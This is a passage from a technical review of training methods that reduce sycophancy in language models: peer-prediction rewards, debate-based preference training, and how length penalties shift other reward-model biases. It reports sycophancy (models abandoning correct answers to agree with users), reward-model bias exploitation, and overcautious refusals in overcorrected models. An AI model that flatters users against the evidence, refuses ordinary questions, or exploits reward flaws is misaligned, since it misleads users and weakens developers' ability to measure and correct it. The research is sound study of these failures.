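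Another limit is that the theorem about answers compares averages over many questions, so individual questions can be exceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues give the example of a question where 90% of the model's honest answers would match the user's view, while the group predicts about 50%. Always agreeing then has an average information score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honest reporting. They consider this the least harmful kind of exception, since the model mostly believes the user's answer anyway. For the same reason, the reward would preserve an error the model sincerely holds.

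The reward also shrinks as the predictions improve. If every response predicted the group's answers exactly, all the scores would be zero. Mytsyk and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would magnify any small differences that remained. They claim only that honest answers receive more reward under the stated conditions, not that the theorems guarantee less sycophancy after training.

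### When every sample follows the user

If all responses give the user's answer and predict it with full confidence, every reward is zero and the group provides no training signal, as can also happen with a correct-answer reward. With 64 samples, a model that follows the user 90% of the time would produce a unanimous group about once in 850 groups.

A group's answers can also be unanimous while its predictions differ. Mytsyk and colleagues print three responses from a training group that was asked whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, after a user claimed that the capital is Erdenet. All three reason that it is Ulaanbaatar and then answer "false", while predicting that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". Scored as a group of three, they would earn −0.77, +1.54 and −0.77. These rewards teach the model to predict that more people will follow the user's claim, but they can't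 reinforce the answer "true" because none of the responses gave it.

Adding a fourth response that answers "true" and predicts 95% makes matters worse.

| Answer | Predicted share of "true" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (wrong) | 95% | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| False (wrong) | 50% | +2.00 | +1.13 |
| False (wrong) | 95% | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| True (correct) | 95% | −2.87 | −1.62 |

The only correct response is the one that training would discourage. A correct-answer reward would have given it an advantage of +1.73.

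Mytsyk and colleagues anticipate this problem and argue that it is temporary. They expect the prediction score to first make the forecasts match the group's behaviour, and the information score can then favour honest answers. They therefore predicted that sycophancy would rise before it fell, and it did in four of the five runs that used any part of the score. In one run, the share of validation answers that changed when the user's claim was present rose from 24% to 31% before falling to 7%. Nobody measured the accuracy of the forecasts during training, so this is indirect evidence for their explanation.

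### Results on true/false questions

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, and 1,000 true/false questions, of which 800 were for training and 100 for testing. Each question came with a user statement such as "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital." The main measure, the flip rate, is one minus the robustness rate.

Training reduced the flip rate from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the statement fell from 97% to 95%. Since every test answer was readable, these figures also give the number of flips in each direction. Before training, the statement turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. After training, it turned 3 right answers wrong and 1 wrong answer right.

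The gain is large, but the test cannot show whether the model learned to ignore the user or to contradict them. In the examples Mytsyk and colleagues print, the user's statement always supports the wrong answer, so a model that rejected every claim would have high accuracy under pressure. It would also have a low flip rate, because the model already answers nearly all the questions correctly when the user makes no claim. The design also uses the correct answers indirectly, since someone has to know the correct answer to write a statement against it.

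The next table compares training runs whose rewards used different parts of the score, including one that rewarded only correct answers. The plain prompt asks only for an answer, while the training prompt also asks for a prediction. Accuracy is measured on questions that include the user's statement.

| Reward | Flip rate, plain prompt | Accuracy, plain prompt | Flip rate, training prompt | Accuracy, training prompt |
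|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 78–80% | 24–26% | 73–74% |
| Full score | 4.0% | 93% | 7.0% | 93% |
| Correct answers only | 5.1% | 95% | 2.0% | 96% |
| Prediction score only | 9.4% | 89% | 3.0% | 94% |
| Information score only | 47.5% | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| Prediction score doubled | 2.0% | 94% | 2.0% | 93% |
| Information score doubled | 9.0% | 90% | 6.1% | 91% |

Mytsyk and colleagues measured the untrained model again for each run, so the correct-answer run had its own starting accuracy, 78% on the plain prompt. It ended within about one point of the full score on flips and two points ahead on accuracy. With 100 questions and one run per reward, these differences mean little. On the training prompt, the correct-answer run was better on both measures. At best, then, the full score matched a correct-answer reward, which is still notable for a reward that doesn't use the correct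 answers. The result also contrasts with Wang and colleagues' accuracy-only run, which stayed near its baseline.

Rewarding the information score alone made the model give the same answer to every question on the training prompt, so its flip rate of 0% isn't evidence of honesty. The model probably settled on one answer because nothing corrected the predictions. When an answer becomes more common but the predictions don't change, its frequency looks more surprising and it gets a higher reward, so training makes it even more common.

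Why the prediction score works on its own is harder to explain, because that score barely depends on the answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two untested explanations. The prompt tells the model that it will earn a reward for surprisingly common answers, which may discourage agreement with the user even when the actual reward scores only the predictions. Or responses that give the group's majority answer may also make better predictions. The untrained model did not follow the user on about four questions in five, so a reward that indirectly favoured the majority answer would reduce bias-following on most questions.

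### Other models and longer conversations

The reduction in flips did not replicate well in other models. Mytsyk and colleagues applied the full score to four more models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On the plain prompt, the flip rate rose from 32.7% to 33.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 10% to 12% for Qwen3-4B, and by 3 points for Gemma-3-4B. None of these changes is distinguishable from noise.

Phi-3-mini's flip rate fell from 22.2% to 13.0%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The automatic rule had selected a checkpoint that gave the same answer to every question, so Mytsyk and colleagues chose an earlier one by hand, based on its accuracy. This was the only run in which the correct answers influenced the choice of checkpoint.

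They also trained the models on a modified version of a second benchmark, SYCON-Bench, in which a user keeps pushing back over five turns. It covers debates, stereotypes and questions with false premises. The main measure is the number of turns before the model first departs from the required answer, which in debates is its own opening answer.

SmolLM3's average rose from 2.78 to 3.56 turns with the full score, and from 2.99 to 3.66 with the correct-answer reward. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because an unreadable answer counts as giving in. With the full score, the number of test dialogues with unreadable answers fell from 50 to 20 out of 200.

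The average rose for all five models, significantly for three. Phi-3-mini gained the most, but mainly in debates, where it went from 1.5 turns to 4.9. A model that never varied its answer would get the full 5 turns in debates. On false premises, where a constant answer does not help, Phi-3-mini rose only from 2.80 to 2.96.

### Cost compared with supervised training

Mytsyk and colleagues compared their method with three others that use the answer key. Synthetic-data tuning trains the model to give the correct answer whatever opinion the user states. Pinpoint tuning changes only 32 attention heads that influence sycophancy. SMART searches for good reasoning paths, then trains the model on them with reinforcement learning.

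| Method | Flip rate, plain prompt | Flip rate, training prompt | Compute, 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.37 |
| Correct-answer reward | 5.1% | 2.0% | 6.85 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3.0% | 19.0% | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17.2% | 16.2% | 1.10, excluding its search |

Synthetic-data tuning did at least as well as the new method on every measure, using about one eightieth of the compute. The true gap is wider because the GRPO figures exclude the compute used to generate 64 responses per question. Smaller groups of responses might use less compute without losing much performance, but Mytsyk and colleagues did not try them. They recommend their method when labels are scarce and compute is plentiful. Even then, 800 labelled true/false questions are a modest requirement, so the method makes most sense for questions that nobody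 can mark, which the experiments do not cover.

### Four ways to score against peers

Mytsyk and colleagues replaced the reward with other rules from the same family to find out what drives the effect. One of these, Peer Truth Serum, requires no prediction. It rewards a response for matching another response, and gives a larger reward if the shared answer has been rare in the model's past responses to that question. If "no" has made up 20% of past answers, a match on "no" receives five times the base reward, and a match on "yes" receives 1.25 times.

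Robust Bayesian Truth Serum scores each response using the answer from one other response and the prediction from another. It makes honesty a stable strategy in any group of three or more, whereas the original rule needs a large group. A randomised version also fixes the group's total score, so collusion cannot raise it.

| Rule | Pays more for rarer answers | Change in flip rate, plain prompt | Change in flip rate, training prompt |
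|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | yes | −19.0 points | −18.5 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | yes | −15.0 points | −24.0 points |
| Robust version | no | +11.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Randomised robust version | no | +0.2 points | −3.6 points |

The rules with the stronger guarantees failed. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy, since GRPO favours an honest response only if it gets a higher reward than the sycophantic ones in its group. Without the extra reward, a group's rewards do not fall when its responses drift towards the user's view.

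They add that four runs on one dataset cannot rule out a simpler cause. The robust rules use two other responses instead of averages over all 64, so their rewards are much noisier, and noise alone could explain both failures. Peer Truth Serum also relies on a match with a single peer, which is weak evidence against that explanation. But the success of the prediction score alone is also evidence against the conjecture, because that score gives no extra reward for a rare answer.

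The word "rarer" can also mislead, because both successful rules reward an answer for exceeding some expectation, not for rarity itself. Under Peer Truth Serum, for example, the chance of a match grows with an answer's current share of the group, while the reward for a match shrinks with its past share. On average, an answer therefore earns more than the base reward only if it has become more common than it was.

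### Agreement with other samples and agreement with the user

A simpler reward that needs no labels gives each response credit for matching the group's most common answer. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 to improve reasoning and called it test-time reinforcement learning. Mytsyk and colleagues know of no attempt to use it against sycophancy.

An answer that matches the majority may resist the user or agree with them, depending on how strong the bias already is. The table compares the majority reward with the information score for three groups, assuming that all responses in a group make the same prediction.

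| Share following the user | Predicted share | Majority reward favours | Information score, following | Information score, resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | resisting | −0.51 | +0.34 |
| 70% | 85% | following | −0.19 | +0.69 |
| 70% | 50% | following | +0.34 | −0.51 |

A majority reward would push a question's rate of bias-following towards zero if it starts at 30%, and towards 100% if it starts at 70%. The Bayesian Truth Serum can reward an honest minority, as in the middle row, but only if the group's predicted rate of bias-following is higher than the actual rate. With the prediction in the last row, it strengthens the bias, as the majority reward does.

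Because SmolLM3 usually resisted the user before training, a majority reward might have produced much of the same improvement on these questions, while reinforcing the errors on the rest. Training with a majority reward on the same 800 prompts would show how much the predictions contribute, but Mytsyk and colleagues did not run that experiment.

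## Ignoring a cue, opposing it, and cues that carry evidence

Most anti-sycophancy rewards are designed to produce a model whose answer does not depend on the cue. That goal suits balanced cues on two-option questions, where the cue carries no information. In use, though, claims by users or experts are often informative. The same statement, such as "field experts recommend B", can carry no evidence if an experimenter inserted it at random, but it is evidence if field experts really do recommend B.

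### When a source is worth following

Suppose a model's own reasoning gives A a 60% chance and B 40%, and a source that is right 80% of the time says B. If the source's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B\mid \text{source says }B)=\frac{0.4\times 0.8}{0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.2}\approx 0.73$$

A model that ignores the source answers A and is wrong in 73% of such cases. If the source is right only half the time, the probability of B stays at 40% and ignoring the source does not reduce accuracy. The table also covers a source that is usually wrong and a model that is more confident in A.

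| How often the source is right | Chance of B, model 60% sure of A | Chance of B, model 90% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 31% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 14% | 3% |

With two options, the best policy accepts the source's answer when the source's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence in the other answer. A source that is right 20% of the time is also informative, because its support for B is a reason to choose A. The model should therefore follow some sources, ignore others and oppose others.

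The independence assumption matters because a cue adds less evidence when it shares a source with the model's own estimate. A claim that most people choose B adds little if the model's 60% estimate already reflects what most people write, and an expert who learned from the same mistaken textbook as the model will repeat the textbook's errors.

### What a reward would need

A correct-answer reward can teach a model to weigh sources if their reliability varies across the training prompts and each prompt shows how reliable its source is. Suppose half the prompts quote a source that was right on 80 of its last 100 questions, the other half quote one that was right on 50, and each source stays that accurate in the training data. The best policy then ignores the second source and follows the first unless the model would otherwise give the other answer a probability above 80%. Without the records,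 the model can learn only the average reliability of 65%, so it will rely too little on the better source and too much on the worse one.

A penalty for following the cue would distort this lesson. If the model is 75% sure of A and a source that is right 80% of the time says B, the chance of B is 57%. A reward for correct answers favours B, but EIT's reward favours A because the chance of B is below its threshold of about 61%. Rate matching would do more damage, since its target doesn't account for the source. To correct this in the worked example, the designer would have to raise the target for B from 40% to 73%, and would have to trust the model's clean rates to calculate that figure.

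The record must also come from somewhere the source cannot edit. If a user types "I was right on 80 of my last 100 questions", that is just another cue, because anyone can make the claim. A developer could supply genuine records through instructions that users cannot edit, and include training examples in which users boast of records that do not predict their accuracy.

### The true-authority test

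Wang and colleagues checked whether EIT had made Qwen3-4B too sceptical of real expertise. They added expert endorsements to MMLU-Pro questions, and the endorsed option was always correct.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.33% | 76.67% |
| Accuracy with a correct endorsement | 84.67% | 89.33% |
| Gain from the endorsement | 7.34 points | 12.67 points |

They conclude that EIT trains a model to verify claims of authority rather than reject them all. But they define epistemic independence as invariance to the cue, and an invariant model would gain nothing from an endorsement. The trained model gained more from endorsements than the untrained one did, so by their own definition it had become more dependent on the cue.

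The change may also be noise. Wang and colleagues give no sample size, but the smallest number of questions that fits all four percentages is 150. If they used 150, the endorsement added a net 11 correct answers before training and 19 after, and chance could account for the difference of eight.

Endorsing only correct options cannot distinguish verification from reliance, because both raise accuracy. A better test would present each question twice, once with the correct option endorsed and once with a wrong one. After training, correct endorsements should help more in either case, but wrong ones should do more harm only if the model relies on endorsements instead of using them as a prompt to check the option. The main EIT results suggest reliance, since the gap in Qwen3-4B's accuracy between correct and wrong authority cues widened on both sets of questions. A second version could state each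 expert's track record. A model with calibrated trust would respond more to the expert with the better record, whereas a model that checks everything for itself would respond equally to both.

### Models that stopped accepting corrections

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier anti-sycophancy methods often overcorrect, so that models reject users' correct statements and defend their own mistakes. A likely cause is training data in which the user is always wrong. The user is also always wrong in Beigi and colleagues' own task, either challenging a correct answer or including an error in the question. On such prompts, as in EIT's run with only wrong cues, a reward for correct answers does nothing to discourage rejecting whatever the user says.

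An earlier experiment shows how large the damage can be. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by counting the correct answers in it and in all the turns that followed from it. They then used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward model. They trained one version of each model only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, another only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third on an equal mixture.

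In half of the test dialogues, the model's earlier answer was correct and the other speaker proposed a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed. The table shows averages over three runs for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which an adversary argues for a false answer.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Overall accuracy | Adopts misinformation |
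|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 22.7% |

A model that never changed its answer would score 50% overall. The resist-only model scored well below that, so a failure to change its answers cannot fully explain its low score. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that some resist-only runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. The trade-off is clearer in the two smaller models. Resist-only training raised Mistral-7B's rate of keeping correct answers from 25.3% to 64.7%, but cut its rate of accepting corrections from 65.6% to 22.4%.

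For Llama-3.1-8B, a simple statistical model predicted 96% of the balanced model's decisions to switch or stay. The only significant predictors were the probabilities that the language model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The language model had learned to accept plausible corrections, which uses the part of Bayes' rule that concerns the question. It could not learn the part that concerns the source, because the debaters had no track records.

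### Whether one training run can teach both

More recent results for balanced training are less encouraging. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure two rates in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Yielding is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user writes "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong one, and then "Are you sure?" Updating is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supports the right one. They used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to yield less, to update more, or to do both. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

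| Test questions | Yielding, trained to resist | Updating, trained to resist | Yielding, trained on both | Updating, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training models to resist drastically reduced updating on fact checking, but on PopQA it improved both resisting and updating. Training on both behaviours together reduced yielding and raised updating on three of the four datasets, so the conflict between them is serious but not inevitable. Qwen3-8B, the hardest case, yielded only 17% of the time before training, and training it to resist made it yield more on all four datasets.

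Ma and colleagues trace the conflict to a substantial overlap between the neurons and attention heads behind the two behaviours, so weakening one behaviour tends to weaken the other. They steered the models' activations along directions adjusted to remove this overlap, but the gains were modest and varied by model. Consistency training was similarly unselective, reducing the following of right and wrong suggestions by about the same amount.

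The models also updated less often, by 7 to 15 points on average, when the same note appeared as the user's own claim. Ma and colleagues want updating not to depend on who supplies the evidence. That is a fair standard for an argument the model can check, such as a worked solution. For a bare fact, though, a reference work may deserve more trust than a user's recollection, so it is rational to discount the user's claim somewhat.

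### When a changed answer is a mistake

The same issue affects what counts as yielding. In the worked example, the source's statement raised the chance of B from 40% to 73%, even though the source gave no argument. Ma and colleagues, however, treat a challenge without evidence as supplying no new information. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a changed answer may be a rational update, and that neither switch rates nor accuracy can separate rational from irrational changes of belief.

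SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, separates regressive changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive changes, from wrong to right. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), models under pressure changed their answers to mathematics and medical questions at an overall rate of about 58%, and most of these changes were progressive. A measure that counts every change as a fault would therefore penalise more improvements than errors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses SycEval to track sycophancy through the stages of training but focuses on regressive changes, so a model that had only become less likely to change any answer would look better on that measure.

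However, progressive changes do not prove good judgement. A model that gave in to every rebuttal would also make mostly progressive changes if most of its first answers were wrong. *Room to Reconsider* recommends reporting how often models correct themselves alongside how often they abandon correct answers, and checking for a break-even point before calling pushback harmful. In a simple version of that calculation, a model that is right 80% of the time and abandons 10% of its right answers when challenged loses 8 right answers in every 100. The challenges raise its accuracy only if it corrects more than 8 of its 20 wrong answers, or 40%.

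### Clarifying, aligning or countering

Asking a question is an alternative to accepting or rejecting a claim. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, presented at the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, train a model to choose one of three actions before it writes: clarify, align with the user, or counter the user's claim. The reward for a conversation is

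$$R=\eta\,\text{acc}-\alpha\,n_{\text{clarify}}-\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{no cue}]\,n_{\text{counter}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\text{cue}]\,\text{agree}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer, the two *n* terms count clarifying questions and counters, and agree is 1 if the answer matches the user's claim. The four coefficients vary during training, and the model's prompt includes their values. A second policy learns to pick suitable values based on the user's message. For each question, the method samples 64 conversations, finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and fine-tunes the model on the best conversation that used that sequence.

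On a revised version of MMLU, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed a misleading hint fell from 44% to 12%, and its accuracy on those prompts rose from 44.8% to 64.5%. The tests contain either misleading claims or no claim, so they do not measure whether the model agrees with users who are right.

The reward gives reason for doubt, because its last term penalises agreement whether or not the user is correct. On a two-option question, giving the user's answer is worthwhile only when it is correct with probability above

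$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2\eta}$$

With η = 1 and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%, so in the worked example the model gets a higher expected reward by rejecting the source, even though the source's answer is 73% likely to be right. With γ = 1, agreeing never gives the higher expected reward. Ranaldi and Pucci avoid this problem in their experiments because the misleading claims always name a wrong answer. For users who are sometimes right, avoiding it would again require equal reward gaps on supportive and adversarial prompts.

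Asking for clarification is most valuable when it reveals how reliable the user is. Suppose the model is 60% sure of A, and a user who says B is equally likely to be a specialist, who is right 95% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. Without asking, the model's best answer is B, which is correct 64% of the time. If the model first asks how the user knows, and can trust the reply, it can answer B for the specialist and A for the guesser, which raises its accuracy to 75%. With η = 1, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking, α, is below about 0.11. The smallest non-zero α in the training grid is 0.25, so asking would not be worthwhile at any non-zero setting.

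On questions with false premises, the coefficients changed behaviour broadly as intended. When γ was low, raising α reduced the share of conversations that opened with a clarifying question from 72% to 14%. When α was low, raising γ increased countering from 18% to 68%. But with both coefficients at zero, the model opened with a question only 6% of the time, even though asking carried no penalty. This pattern doesn't fit a policy that only weighs the penalty for asking against the benefit.

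### Planted claims and informative claims

Invariance is the safer goal where someone can plant claims. Anyone can write "experts agree on B", so an attacker can easily control the answers of a model that has learned to follow such sentences. Suppose genuine claims are right 80% of the time and planted ones are always wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time on its own gains from following every claim only if fewer than 25% are planted. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the limit is about 6%. A stronger model therefore has less to gain from following claims, and attackers will plant more of them once they know that the model follows them.

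An invariant model is also more useful as a second opinion. A user who already knows what the expert said can combine that with an answer the model reached independently. If the model says B only because the expert did, the user may count the same evidence twice. This matters most for models that grade other systems' work, where the author of a text has an interest in the grade. Wang and colleagues have such evaluations in mind for EIT. The misinformation results from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also offer some support, because resist-only training produced the lowest average misinformation rate. But that average varied widely between runs, and a model can also lower its rate by refusing to answer.

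Calibrated trust is more useful where the other party knows something the model does not. A programmer who reports that the suggested fix failed has seen an error message that the model hasn't, and a model that sticks to its first answer can't help her. The same applies when models work together. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a Llama-3.1-70B model with a weaker 8B model to discuss trivia questions. Balanced training of the larger model raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made the result depend much less on which model spoke first. Training it only to resist lowered the team's accuracy.

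Much of the disagreement is about who can write to the prompt. A developer could train a model to ignore claims of authority in user messages but to trust sources as far as their records justify when the system supplies those records. Both kinds of training could use the same correct-answer reward, with only the reliability of the claims differing between user messages and sources with supplied records. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues gave no source a track record, so they leave open whether a model can learn to use a genuine record without also trusting a forged one.

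## Whether suppressing one bias strengthens another

On questions it cannot answer, a model trained to ignore cues may reason more carefully, or it may fall back on another habit, such as choosing the first option. The best-studied version of this problem concerns length. Reward models tend to score longer responses higher, so developers often subtract a penalty for length, much as they might subtract one for following a cue.

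*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting a reward model for one bias can replace it with another. A reward model relies on several superficial traits, including length, confident wording and agreement with the user, which correlate with one another and partly with quality. If the reward for one trait is removed, the language model can still learn to exploit the others.

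### How removing one reward affects other traits

Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding up three traits, each measured in standard deviations:

$$r = a\cdot\text{length} + b\cdot\text{confidence} + w\cdot\text{accuracy}$$

Only accuracy matters to the developer. If the traits follow a normal distribution across the starting model's responses, optimal training with a KL coefficient β shifts the average of each trait by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing the length term therefore changes the averages by

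$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{a\rho}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}=-\frac{a\sigma}{\beta}$$

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and σ is the correlation between length and accuracy. Shapira and colleagues derived a similar covariance rule for agreement, but here it applies to traits that the correction does not target.

In the next table, all three weights are 1, β is 4 and σ is 0.3, and confidence and accuracy are assumed to be uncorrelated. Each cell shows how far training moves the average from its starting value.

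| Length and confidence | Confidence, full reward | Confidence, length term removed | Accuracy, full reward | Accuracy, length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.5 | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.325 | +0.25 |
| ρ = 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.325 | +0.25 |
| ρ = +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.325 | +0.25 |

Without the length term, confidence always rises by 0.25, the amount that the reward for confidence supports on its own. If longer responses are less confident, the reward for length had been holding confidence down, so removing it lets confidence rise. If longer responses are more confident, removing it reduces both biases. Accuracy falls in every row because longer responses were also more accurate.

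The reward for confidence never changes in this example, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as redirected optimisation pressure. An excessive penalty does add pressure. Removing the bias requires subtracting only 1 from the weight on length. Subtracting 2 would raise confidence by 0.375 in the first row and reduce the gain in accuracy to 0.175.

Their definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, covering any change in another superficial trait, in either direction, if true quality does not improve. In their simulated example of harmful substitution, the two biases have a correlation of +0.5. The correction reduces the second bias by 0.156, and true reward falls by 0.094. Both biases shrink, so the damage comes from losing a trait that correlates with quality. Anyone applying the definition should report the direction of each change.

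### Why a correction can pass its own test

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The simplest correction uses regression to estimate how much the reward depends on length in those responses, then subtracts the estimated effect, so the remaining dependence in the same responses is zero by construction.

They prove that no score computed from the audit data can show whether the correction will work after training, even if the true quality of every audited response is known. They construct four starting models with the same audit data, reward and correction. After training, two improve and two get worse, and in each pair one model also shifts on the second bias. The models differ only in how the traits correlate in their own responses, which the audit data does not contain.

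According to a companion theorem, measuring quality and the other biases on the trained models' responses is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The impossibility result does not apply when the audit responses come from the starting model itself. A developer can then weight them by *e*^(*r*/β) to estimate the trained model's averages before training it. The estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

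Lamparth and colleagues tested the gap on real reward models using a correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest, with and without the correction. Across all responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

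However, selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and the correction often failed in that setting. In the following table, a win rate below 50% means that the corrected reward model picked worse responses than the original did, according to an automatic comparison that adjusts for length.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | Within-prompt correlation, after | Win rate after correction |
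|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the four newer models (all but Skywork-Llama-8B), the reward depended more strongly on length after the correction than before, with shorter responses scoring higher. Differences between prompts can cause this. If requests for essays get longer responses and higher scores than requests for a single fact, reward and length correlate overall even if length doesn't affect the reward within a prompt. Subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer responses to every prompt. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the dependence within a prompt is what matters for training.

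The effects on quality were small. The win rate was significantly below 50% for two models and significantly above it for two others, including Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, whose dependence on length had grown most. The largest loss on grade-school mathematics problems was 3.6 points, for AllenAI's model. Lamparth and colleagues did not track other biases in this test, so the test shows that a correction can fail under selection, but not that the bias moved elsewhere.

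### A length penalty during training

Their GRPO experiment did track other traits. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general prompts. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each value of λ with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they had the trained models answer trivia questions and state the probability that each answer was correct.

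| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia, free-form | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

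At λ = 8, the model wrote shorter responses, got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. MMLU accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge.

The result is clearer evidence of a harmful side effect than of substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points from λ = 0 to λ = 8, with 4 points coming from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained model's responses when they were more confident. They also did not count refusals, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. The size of that drop is uncertain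 too, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%.

Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens, while training with λ = 4 left them at about their original length. At that setting, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to establish clearly with four seeds. The stronger penalty, λ = 8, did more than remove the length bias. It made responses much shorter than before training, as a negative weight on length would in the example above. Much of the damage may therefore come from rewarding brevity, which a developer could avoid with a weaker penalty.

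Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar observation by Miao and colleagues (2025) that models trained with a length penalty still deteriorated late in training, and that the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure whether the penalty had made refusals more common.

Penalising length can also remove useful reasoning. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a rubric-based reward and a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cut the reward to zero at 16,000. The model scored 20.9 on the benchmark CL-bench, compared with 22.8 before reinforcement learning and 24.6 after reinforcement learning without the penalty. The penalty more than erased the gain from reinforcement learning, probably because some of the tasks needed long reasoning.

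### The link between length and sycophancy

The effect of a length penalty on sycophancy depends on whether a model's sycophantic responses tend to be shorter or longer than its other responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault. Responses that a language-model judge labelled as endorsing the writer were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

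The result was different under a second measure, the same models' separate verdicts on whether the writer was at fault. When a model found the writer not at fault, its written response was only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72% of responses. Neither label came from a human rater, so the discrepancy shows that the result depends on how sycophancy is defined, not that people and models disagree about it. The judge's label may be the better guide to length because it describes the response whose length was measured.

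If endorsing responses are shorter, a length penalty favours endorsement. At λ = 8, and assuming four characters per token, a response that is 124.5 characters shorter gains about 2.5 points of reward. Yet the GRPO experiment found no significant increase in sycophancy when users asked "Are you sure?" Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the rate was already too high to rise much, but at around 60% it could still have risen substantially. Abandoning an answer under questioning may have little to do with endorsing someone's conduct.

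They also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues that suggests the opposite. In that study, training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for long responses also increased the other, so reducing one might reduce both. Since the direction of the effect varies between settings, a developer who subtracts agreement from a learned reward cannot assume that length will stay the same. Among responses like those to the Reddit posts, an agreement penalty would favour longer ones.

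### What carries over to penalties on cues

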